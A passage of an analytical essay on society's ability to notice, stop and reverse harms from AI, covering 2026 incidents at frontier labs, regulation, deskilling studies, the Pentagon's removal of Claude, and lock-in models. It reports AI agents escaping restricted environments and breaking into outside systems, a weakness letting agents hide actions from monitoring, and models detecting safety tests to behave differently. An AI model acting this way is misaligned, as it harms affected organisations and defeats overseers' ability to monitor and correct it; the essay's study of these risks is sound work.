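In September another of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

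Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. The company reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Weeks or months are a great improvement on five years, but the comparison is slightly too favourable to the companies. Hugging Face, a technology firm, could detect an intrusion and make it public, whereas a welfare claimant with a false debt had to work out alone what had gone wrong. The companies also paused training and testing rather than services in public use, so no hospital or bank had to manage without a model for 11 days. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone could withdraw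 an AI system that other people depended on.

The September incident also came about a month after OpenAI announced its stricter safeguards, so the first repairs had left gaps. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

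OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The organisations need this information to check their systems, but no scheme to compensate them for any losses, like those of the three governments, has followed.

### Pledges, an accord and some laws

The companies themselves decided when to stop and restart. Most of the rules they changed were also their own, and a company can withdraw such a rule as easily as it adopts one.

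In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more powerful models, since 2023. *Semafor* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer without the old pledge. But its critics could fairly conclude that a voluntary promise is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when a pause would set a developer back the most.

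OpenAI still has a commitment of this kind, to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot safeguard. It cites the August pause as an example. The company itself judges whether a system meets that condition.

On 29 September, after several AI executives had called for slower development, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page document with several layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team to make sure that the controls work, and bring in independent outside auditors. Models had gained unintended access to other systems that summer, and the companies also promised to prevent this.

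The accord would be a sensible set of rules if someone could enforce it. Signing was voluntary, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that it seems to have no legal force. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and nothing published by October gave his new task force the job of enforcing the accord. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities is not due until the start of February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

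Illinois took a firmer approach in 2026 by putting audits of AI developers into law, which the state can enforce even if a company changes its mind. But this is only one state's law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there was little record of their use to judge. They also apply mainly to models offered on the European market, but the September incident involved a research model.

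At almost the same time, the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *The National Law Review*. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were not ready. But the high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so although Europe has new powers over the makers of general-purpose models, it will wait longer for protection against a repeat of the Dutch scandal. Even when the rules apply, they will probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

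The table applies the four questions to all five cases.

| Case | Noticed? | Stopped? | Harm repaired? | Rule changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2014, by government lawyers | 2019, under pressure from court cases | Mostly, in money; second settlement agreed in 2025 | Averaging ended; many wider reforms accepted only in principle |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2014, by a parents' lawyer | 2019, after press and parliamentary pressure | Partly; many parents still waiting in 2025 | Hardship clause added; direct payment to providers postponed |
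| Horizon | From 2000, by subpostmasters | Prosecutions by 2015; a later version of the software stayed in use | Largely, in money; 87% of claims settled | Convictions quashed by law; rule on computer evidence under review in 2025 |
| OpenAI's agents | Within days in July | Some training, twice, for two weeks and 11 days | Over 100 organisations informed | Company's own security standards |
| Anthropic's agents | Within about three months | Some tests and training, for several weeks | No public compensation scheme | Company's own practices |

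Institutions did best at stopping the immediate activity once they accepted that something was wrong. They did worst at changing the wider rules, and this was true of the frontier companies too.

### The mistakes nobody noticed

These cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate for adjustment, since each was recorded only because somebody noticed the error. Nobody knows how many serious mistakes there were in total, and three corrections would be a good result out of four mistakes but a terrible one out of 40.

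The known cases were also easier to notice. Victims received letters demanding a specific sum, and many knew they did not owe it. By contrast, if hundreds of employers used an AI system that ranked good applicants from one region too low, each of those applicants would get an ordinary rejection and have no reason to suspect the software.

Even the Horizon scandal could have stayed hidden for longer. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, and it took years for them to find one another. The Post Office's earlier accounting program, Capture, was in use in the 1990s, but the government did not open a compensation scheme for its victims until decades later. In October 2026 ministers announced an independent investigation into other software the Post Office used before Horizon.

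People complain when they are severely harmed, so the worst mistakes may usually come to light. That is plausible for false debts and prison sentences, but much less so for diffuse harms or a gradual loss of skill.

### Correctors who did not rely on the system

The courts, newspapers and parliaments that corrected the errors behind the three scandals could work without the faulty systems. Australian judges decided cases without income averaging, and Dutch reporters found affected parents without the tax authority's risk model.

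Horizon is a partial exception. In the criminal trials, its records were often the main evidence that money was missing, so the courts relied on the system that the defendants were blaming. More than 700 branch managers were convicted. The correction started in a civil case, where the claimants obtained records of known errors and the judge examined the software itself. This correction was by far the slowest of the three. That fits the idea that institutions correct a system less well when they rely on it, although the delay could have other causes, such as the isolation of the victims and the Post Office's power to prosecute.

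An institution could judge badly even when it did not depend on the automated system. The Dutch Council of State did not need the risk model, yet it upheld the authority's harsh demands for years because it interpreted the law the same way.

Advanced AI could spread this kind of reliance much further, for instance if a judge, a reporter and a regulator all used the same model to search the documents in a case about that model. In September, OpenAI already relied on AI agents to find weaknesses in its defences. METR and Redwood independently reviewed its internal system, but they did so as a pilot project with the company's cooperation.

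## Whether an economy can stop depending on AI

A tax office depends on its AI system if it can no longer assess returns without it. OpenAI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, but it could probably have hired people to do much of that work more slowly. If so, it used the agents without depending on them.

The simplest way to test whether an economy can stop depending on AI is to switch the AI off. Suppose two insurers each use AI to settle 90% of their claims, and the system fails for a fortnight. At one, staff settle the urgent claims by hand while other customers wait. At the other, nobody remembers how to settle a claim, so payments stop. A survey of AI use would show the same figure for both firms. The training pauses of 2026 did not test dependence in this way.

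The answer also depends on what people will accept. A two-week delay might be tolerable for a broken window but not for a family whose house has burned down, so an insurer could depend on AI for urgent claims and merely use it for the rest.

### How use turns into dependence

Skills fade when people stop using them. Claims handlers who only approve the software's decisions get less practice at spotting a suspicious claim, and new recruits may never learn how.

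A company that hands work to AI also loses the staff and older systems that used to do it. If 30 people can supervise AI doing work that once took 300, an insurer will eventually let most of the others leave and stop paying for its old claims software. Both are sensible savings, but to go back, the insurer would have to hire and train people and rebuild a process that few of them had ever seen.

Other investments then start to depend on AI. The insurer might sell policies with hundreds of individually priced conditions, which no person could check in a reasonable time. Garages and hospitals might connect their billing systems to the insurer's software. Withdrawing the AI would then also mean rewriting the policies and changing the billing systems.

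Finally, a firm that stops using AI while its competitors continue is at a disadvantage. An insurer that returned to human claims handlers would lose customers, as would a bank that paid people to review loans. This would happen even if every insurer privately thought the technology was a mistake. None of these pressures requires superintelligence, and all of them could operate long before any state stopped needing its citizens' labour.

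### A toy model of dependence

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate why giving up AI may be much harder for an economy than never adopting it.

Let x be the share of firms that use AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The gain to a firm from using AI is

g + kx − c

Here g is what the firm would gain if no other firm used AI, and kx is the extra gain from other firms' use, for instance because customers now expect instant decisions or because there are fewer trained people to hire. The penalty c is a cost that a government puts on use, such as a tax. Firms take up AI when the net gain is positive and drop it when the net gain is negative. The economist W. Brian Arthur used payoffs of a similar form in 1989 to explain how a technology that gets ahead early can shut out its rivals.

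For g = 1 and k = 3, the table gives the gain at several penalties, first for a firm considering AI when no other firm uses it, and then for a firm in an economy where every firm does.

| Penalty c | Gain if no other firm uses AI | Gain if every firm uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5: firms start using AI | 3.5: firms keep using it |
| 2 | −1: firms stay out | 2: firms keep using it |
| 3.5 | −2.5: firms stay out | 0.5: firms keep using it |
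| 4.5 | −3.5: firms stay out | −0.5: firms stop |

Any penalty above 1 keeps an AI-free economy AI-free, but only a penalty above 4 moves an economy away from AI once every firm uses it. Between 1 and 4, both states are stable, and the economy's starting point determines which one it ends up in.

The threshold between the basins is (c − g)/k, the value of x at which the gain is zero. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 1/3. If the government introduces this penalty when 20% of firms use AI, the gain is 1 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.4, so firms give up AI. If the government waits until 40% use it, the gain is 1 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.2, and AI keeps spreading despite the penalty.

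A government could therefore move the economy out of the AI-dependent basin by raising the penalty above 4. Once AI use had collapsed, it could then lower the penalty to any level above 1 without AI use returning. Alternatively, it could leave the penalty at 2 and persuade more than two thirds of firms to stop using AI together, after which the rest would find it worthwhile to follow. Such a joint exit might cost society less than the firms fear, since part of what each gains from AI may be only the advantage of keeping up with the others.

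It could also reduce k. Suppose a policy of preserving human skills cut k to 0.5, because a firm that gave up AI could then easily find people to do the work. With a penalty of 2, the gain from using AI when every firm uses it would be 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5. Firms would give up AI without any agreement, and the AI-dependent basin would no longer exist at that penalty. Institutions sometimes preserve skills this way. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

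Real firms would stop using AI at different penalty levels, which would blur the threshold and could remove it. The model also assumes a government can simply choose the penalty, which is less realistic if the institutions that set it depend on AI themselves.

### Which remedies count as adaptation

A tax on AI raises c, and keeping people in practice lowers k. Both measures change the shape of the basins, but x still describes the economy, so both are adaptation under the 2004 definition. An agreement among firms to stop using AI together is also adaptation under that definition. Under the 2010 definition, any of these measures becomes transformation if it moves the economy out of the AI-dependent basin. A rule that made AI safer while every firm kept using it would be adaptation under both definitions.

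Adding a second variable, the stock of human skill, makes the model more realistic and more worrying. Suppose this stock shrinks slowly while firms use AI, and k rises as it shrinks. In an economy with no penalty, k might rise from 0.5 to 3 over 20 years. The penalty needed to end AI use would then rise from just above 1.5 to more than 4. The share of firms using AI could be 100% throughout, so no one could detect the change by tracking it. The loss of skill works here like the build-up of phosphorus around the lake.

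Adding skill to the equations improves the description but does not transform the economy, because skill mattered all along. Under the 2004 definition, a transformation creates something the old description had no place for. Some insurers already sell policies that pay a fixed sum when, for example, a flood gauge passes a certain level. These policies require hardly any judgement about individual claims, whether by people or by AI. If most insurance worked this way, the share of firms using AI to settle claims would no longer be a very useful measure of the industry, and a description would need a new variable for the share of cover that pays out on a measurement. Customers would also be buying a different product, and some would not be paid for damage because the gauge did not register it.

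### What adoption figures measure

Surveys show that AI use is rising quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Anthropic says that around 500 US federal, state and local government organisations use its Claude models, and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Nobody has independently checked the company's figures.

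All of these figures are estimates of x in the toy model, and they are of little use for estimating k. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements counts the same as one that could not pay its staff without AI. The share of working hours, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, better measures how much people use AI, but it doesn't show what would happen if they stopped. Comparing Eurostat's 20% with the threshold of a third doesn't make sense either, because the threshold came from invented numbers.

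To measure dependence on AI, researchers would have to ask how long an organisation could do its essential work without AI, how many of its staff had done that work unaided in the past year, and when the organisation had last tried working without AI. Answers to the last question would be the most reliable, because managers may be wrong about what their staff can still do.

### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics ran it on some days and not others, so the researchers could see how doctors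 who had become used to AI performed without it.

In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In a similar period afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

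The study was observational, however, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see many more people on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and their patients may have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they could not rule out other causes. The fall was largest at the clinics with the best results beforehand, which might partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

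*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
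|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their study has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors who are still learning would also be expected to improve over two years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

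Other research is also mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the study's length makes it hard to separate AI's effect from ordinary learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one.

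How much skill doctors lose is therefore uncertain, and the Norwegian results suggest that they may be able to recover it. That is encouraging for a hospital that wants to withdraw AI after a year or two. But every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Nobody has yet tested what happens when AI is removed from a profession whose members all learned the job with it, which is the most important experiment for understanding long-term dependence.

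The Polish result, if it holds up, also suggests that regular practice without AI, a popular remedy, may not be enough to keep people ready to take over. The Polish doctors had such practice because the software was off on some days, but their results without it seem to have fallen anyway. The tax authority could have its 50 new employees work regularly without AI, but people may also need feedback on their unaided work.

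### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. According to *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, a summary by the law firm Taft, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk.

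A Pentagon memo of 6 March then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Commanders could request an exemption only for critical activities with "no viable alternative". A list of these requests would be a good guide to where the Pentagon depended on Claude.

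The hardest part was Maven, a platform from the company Palantir that military staff use to analyse intelligence and select targets. In Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Jeans and Stone reported that Palantir had built prompts and workflows in Maven with Anthropic's tools. A source told them that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, but they could not establish how long this would take. Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified system, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains. Quinn relayed reports that some Pentagon workers thought Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up.

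Accounts conflict on how far the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including through Maven and in operations against Iran. Palantir's technology chief says the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though he and Michael both have an obvious interest in describing the change as a success.

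The Pentagon says the removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than the order allowed. None of these reports gives the cost. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that the time taken showed that such systems are "not just plug and play". Seven months is still quick for a military bureaucracy in the middle of a war, and it suggests that a determined government can remove a deeply embedded model if it has others to replace it.

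The removal may not last. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, a month after a judge in California ruled against the government's broader restrictions. By November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Outside the Pentagon, the government largely reversed the phase-out. Its purchasing agency ended its agreement with Anthropic early in the year, but on 27 October it offered agencies a new one with a 40% discount.

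### Removing Huawei from telephone networks

CBS News notes that the American government had earlier taken similar action against foreign companies such as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. Governments feared China could use Huawei's equipment for spying or sabotage. Removal of this equipment began before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and its costs are better known.

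In July 2020 the British government told mobile operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this and earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and to delay the country's 5G network by two to three years. BT, one of the largest operators, estimated its own share of the cost at about £500 million.

The United States offered to pay smaller carriers, many of them rural, to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the approved costs of the carriers' plans later came to $4.98 billion, so the money covered only about 40% of the total. Congress didn't authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, and many carriers put off the work in the meantime.

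These removals were straightforward in important ways. Ericsson and Nokia sold equipment that did the same job, engineers knew how to install it, and rival British operators faced the same deadline, so none lost customers by complying alone. Britain still allowed more than seven years for the work, and the first American budget was less than half of what the carriers needed. Governments planning to withdraw AI from a public service should probably expect their first estimates to be too low as well.

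### Replacing a supplier and doing without AI

Neither the Pentagon nor the telephone companies gave up the technology. The Pentagon moved from Claude to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and callers kept using their phones. In the toy model, changing suppliers does not change x, so it counts as adaptation under both definitions. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence that an organisation can stop depending on AI.

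Doing without AI would be harder than replacing Huawei equipment in some ways and easier in others. It would be harder because a tax office cannot order experienced assessors the way a phone company can order new equipment. It would be easier because the tax office has no equipment to replace on thousands of masts. The office could also withdraw AI from one kind of return at a time, starting with those its staff could still assess, whereas a phone company has to keep its whole network connected during the replacement.

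Replacing a supplier can even deepen dependence on AI as a whole. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and proposed having several. Having several models gives good protection against a supplier that fails, raises its prices or refuses a customer's terms, but it also removes one of the more persuasive reasons for keeping people who can do the work unaided. During the phase-out, one American official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any work they hadn't put through AI at least once.

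Having several suppliers also helps little if their models share a fault. If models from three companies all misread the same kind of satellite image, switching between them would not correct the error. The only useful backup would be an analyst who could read the image herself. The Pentagon could find out whether it still has enough such analysts by running an exercise with all of its models turned off for a day. An insurer or a tax office could run the same test. A bad result would be much more useful while former staff were still young enough to rehire.

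## What happens when AI systems help govern their own use

In the toy model of dependence, a government could set any penalty on the use of AI. A real finance ministry would first want an estimate of what the penalty would cost, and it might use AI to produce that estimate, draft the law and check which firms were complying. The ministry and its software would then form an AI-coupled system, meaning an institution or sector whose decisions and AI systems depend on each other, so that nobody can change one without changing the other.

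Such a system could entrench its own governance in four ways. AI could supply the information people use to judge it. It could write and enforce the rules. It could preserve the goals of a ruler or an institution by avoiding the turnover that comes with human staff. And it could shape the opinions that lead people to demand change. None of this requires an AI system to want power. Existing systems provide some evidence about AI's influence on information and opinion, and a little about its role in writing rules. The argument about preserving goals is almost entirely about AI that nobody has built.

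### Information that comes from the system under review

As in the Horizon trials, people may have to judge a system on evidence that comes from the system itself. An advanced AI model may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared five arrangements for governing AI, along with nuclear inspections as a possible model, and asked when disclosure helps an overseer. A court can order a company to reveal how its sentencing tool works, and any trained statistician can then check it. But if a model can tell a test from ordinary use and changes its behaviour accordingly, an inspector with full access to the model and its training records might still not know how it would behave in use. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected safety tests with close to 80% accuracy.

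Disclosure also fails when a company writes its own safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because no outsider has the authority to act on what the company discloses. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI was a small step away from this arrangement.

Rost rated each arrangement on six requirements drawn from political theory. People's ability to contest decisions was strained or failing in five of the six cases. The power to correct or stop a system varied more and depended mainly on the law. The US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall medical devices, received a strong rating, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot make a developer change or delay a model, received a failing one. This supports the case for adjustment, since a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. But the regulator may not know that a shutdown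 is needed if its evidence comes from the system.

Rost made all 36 ratings alone, using his own framework. The arrangements for the most capable AI were also voluntary, so his comparison cannot show whether capable AI or weak institutions caused the strain. He presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

Officials may also lose the ability to question what AI tells them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen through policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. AI systems that select news to hold attention would keep officials busy with the latest crisis. Careful human judgement would look slow and expensive, so agencies would delegate more, and the people who could have challenged the AI would lose their skills or leave. An appeals process would help little if other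 AI systems handled the appeals, and it might make the arrangement look more accountable than it was.

These steps are plausible, but the numbers used to support them are not. In Sahoo's model, human capacity shrinks by 8% a year under full delegation and by another 9% when it goes unused, and the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. The main equation has no term that would let training or practice rebuild capacity, so irreversibility is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The historical check also fails, because it puts American spending on prevention in 2007 at both $150 billion and about 86% of federal spending, which was well over $2 trillion that year.

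Agencies could still usefully follow Sahoo's suggestion to record how often people challenge AI's recommendations. A falling rate would be a warning sign, although it could also mean that the recommendations had improved.

### Writing and enforcing the rules

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters and later learned that ChatGPT had written it. This did no obvious harm, because the councillors could read the text and repeal it. Problems would start if AI drafted rules too complicated for anyone to apply or amend without it. If a legislature then wanted to stop using AI in disability assessments, its drafting software might report that the change would conflict with hundreds of other provisions, and nobody would be able to check whether this was true.

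Political choices already become harder to trace when laws are put into practice. Rost points out that in the EU, standards bodies turn the AI Act's general requirements, such as fairness and human oversight, into technical specifications, so engineers end up settling questions that belong to legislators. If AI systems wrote the specifications, citizens would find it even harder to trace who decided what.

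Enforcement by AI could also block gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen linked such change to the freedom people have in interpreting and enforcing rules. A caseworker can read an outdated rule generously, and after enough caseworkers have done so, legislators may rewrite it. Software that applied every rule exactly as written would prevent this. But uniform enforcement has advantages, since officials can't bend the rules for their friends, and a bad rule affects enough people to get noticed. Robodebt treated so many people in the same wrong way that they could sue together.

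### Goals that outlast the people who set them

Institutions change partly because judges retire, officials take other jobs, and their successors bring different views. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that AGI could end this source of change. They concluded that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any goals without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions of years.

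*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, describes how a single power that dominates the world could use AI to make its constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put this AGI in charge of the country, or build its police and military robots to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all. Because the systems that do the daily work would change as they learn, it would reload the original to check that they still kept to their goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. Two countries could make a treaty binding in the same way if each could verify that the other's robots were loyal to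 the treaty.

Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design a population that approved of them. If lock-in means a state that is hard to reverse even if most people want to, a designed population is an awkward case, because nobody would want to reverse it. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. On that definition, a contented society can be locked in. It would also be very bad at correcting mistakes, since no one would see anything to correct.

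A government could gain permanent control in stages. If its power were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the following 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent lock-in could therefore pass before anyone had the technology to make it permanent. It might pass during what looked like a temporary emergency measure, such as surveillance to stop people making bioweapons.

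These arguments concern future technology and assume that developers learn to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will happen, only that they are reasonably likely within our lifetimes. In a companion essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he cautions that his suggested responses are not deeply vetted. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he called this a weak point of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was supported only by some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. "AGI and Lock-in" is a more careful treatment, but it was also written without a working example to study.

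A modest version could come much sooner. If a welfare agency trained a model on its decisions from 2026 and then laid off its caseworkers, the model would keep applying that year's judgements until someone retrained it, and each year fewer people would know what to change.

### What people come to believe

Developers train chatbots partly on what users write and prefer, and the chatbots' answers influence what users think. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that evidence can hardly shift.

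In one model, an AI system and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements of it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone.

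Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. One trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old beliefs by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is above 1, the weight of old beliefs grows exponentially while new measurements add weight only at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. If it is below 1, everyone eventually arrives at the right answer. In simulations, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a wrong number every time when it was 1.1. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

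The condition is harder to meet in real life than it looks here. As Qiu and colleagues point out, people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a chatbot with millions of users doesn't necessarily meet the condition. People in the model also never talk to one another. Fact-checking, and AI that learns from sources other than human opinion, would move the group back towards the truth. Qiu and colleagues don't know what the combined effect would be.

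They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI language model played 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had access only to the group's beliefs. On all four topics, opinion ended up near one end of the scale. But language models playing people may be much easier to sway than real people, and these received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

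Finally, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, measuring how varied the ideas in the users' own messages were. On morality, politics and religion, variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three points they could study where a new version of a model replaced an old one, though the results on some other measures were less clear. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

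They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also measure what people asked a chatbot about, not what they believed. Someone who stops discussing abortion with ChatGPT may not have changed her mind about it. Even a real loss of variety would not show that people were converging on something false.

The study therefore provides some evidence that model updates affect what users write, but very little that anyone's beliefs are locked in. It did not cover opinions about AI itself, which matter most for governance because people who want to know whether chatbots need stricter rules may well ask a chatbot.

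### A penalty that weakens with reliance

The toy model can show how these routes might affect a government's power to change course. In that model, a firm gained g + kx − c from using AI, where x is the share of firms using it, c is a fixed penalty for using it, g = 1 and k = 3. Any penalty above 4 made firms give up AI, even if all of them were using it.

Now suppose the penalty weakens as firms come to rely on AI. Officials get their cost estimates from AI, inspectors need it to find out who is cheating, and voters hear about the policy from chatbots. The government announces a penalty of 6, but the penalty that firms actually face is

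c = 6(1 − 0.5x)

The penalty is 6 when no firm uses AI but only 3 when every firm does. At that point the gain from using AI is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, so firms keep using it. A fixed penalty of 6 would have made the gain −2 and ended the dependence. If the penalty falls by half, the government would have to start it above 8 to get the same result. If reliance weakens the penalty by more than half, the required starting penalty rises steeply.

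| Fall in the penalty when every firm uses AI | Starting penalty needed to end AI use |
|---|---|
| None | Above 4 |
| 50% | Above 8 |
| 75% | Above 16 |
| 90% | Above 40 |
| 100% | No penalty is enough |

Raising a penalty is adaptation under the 2004 definition, so lock-in can remove adaptability as well as transformability. A society can't always fall back on a change of regime after adjustment has failed. A government that can't keep a tax on AI in force is unlikely to manage a redesign of the whole economy. There is a precedent in natural resource management. Walker and colleagues observe that adaptive management, in which managers treat their policies as experiments and learn from the results, has often failed because existing governance structures prevented it from working.

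In the model, firms can still reverse full reliance on AI if enough of them stop using it together. With a penalty that falls from 6 to 3, the threshold is at x = 5/6, so if slightly more than a sixth of firms stopped, the penalty would recover enough to make the rest stop too. Even if full reliance reduced the penalty from 6 to zero, the threshold would be at 5/9, and a joint exit by about 45% of firms would be enough. Someone would have to organise the exit, though, and that would usually be the government, whose power would have weakened.

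### What a society needs in order to transform

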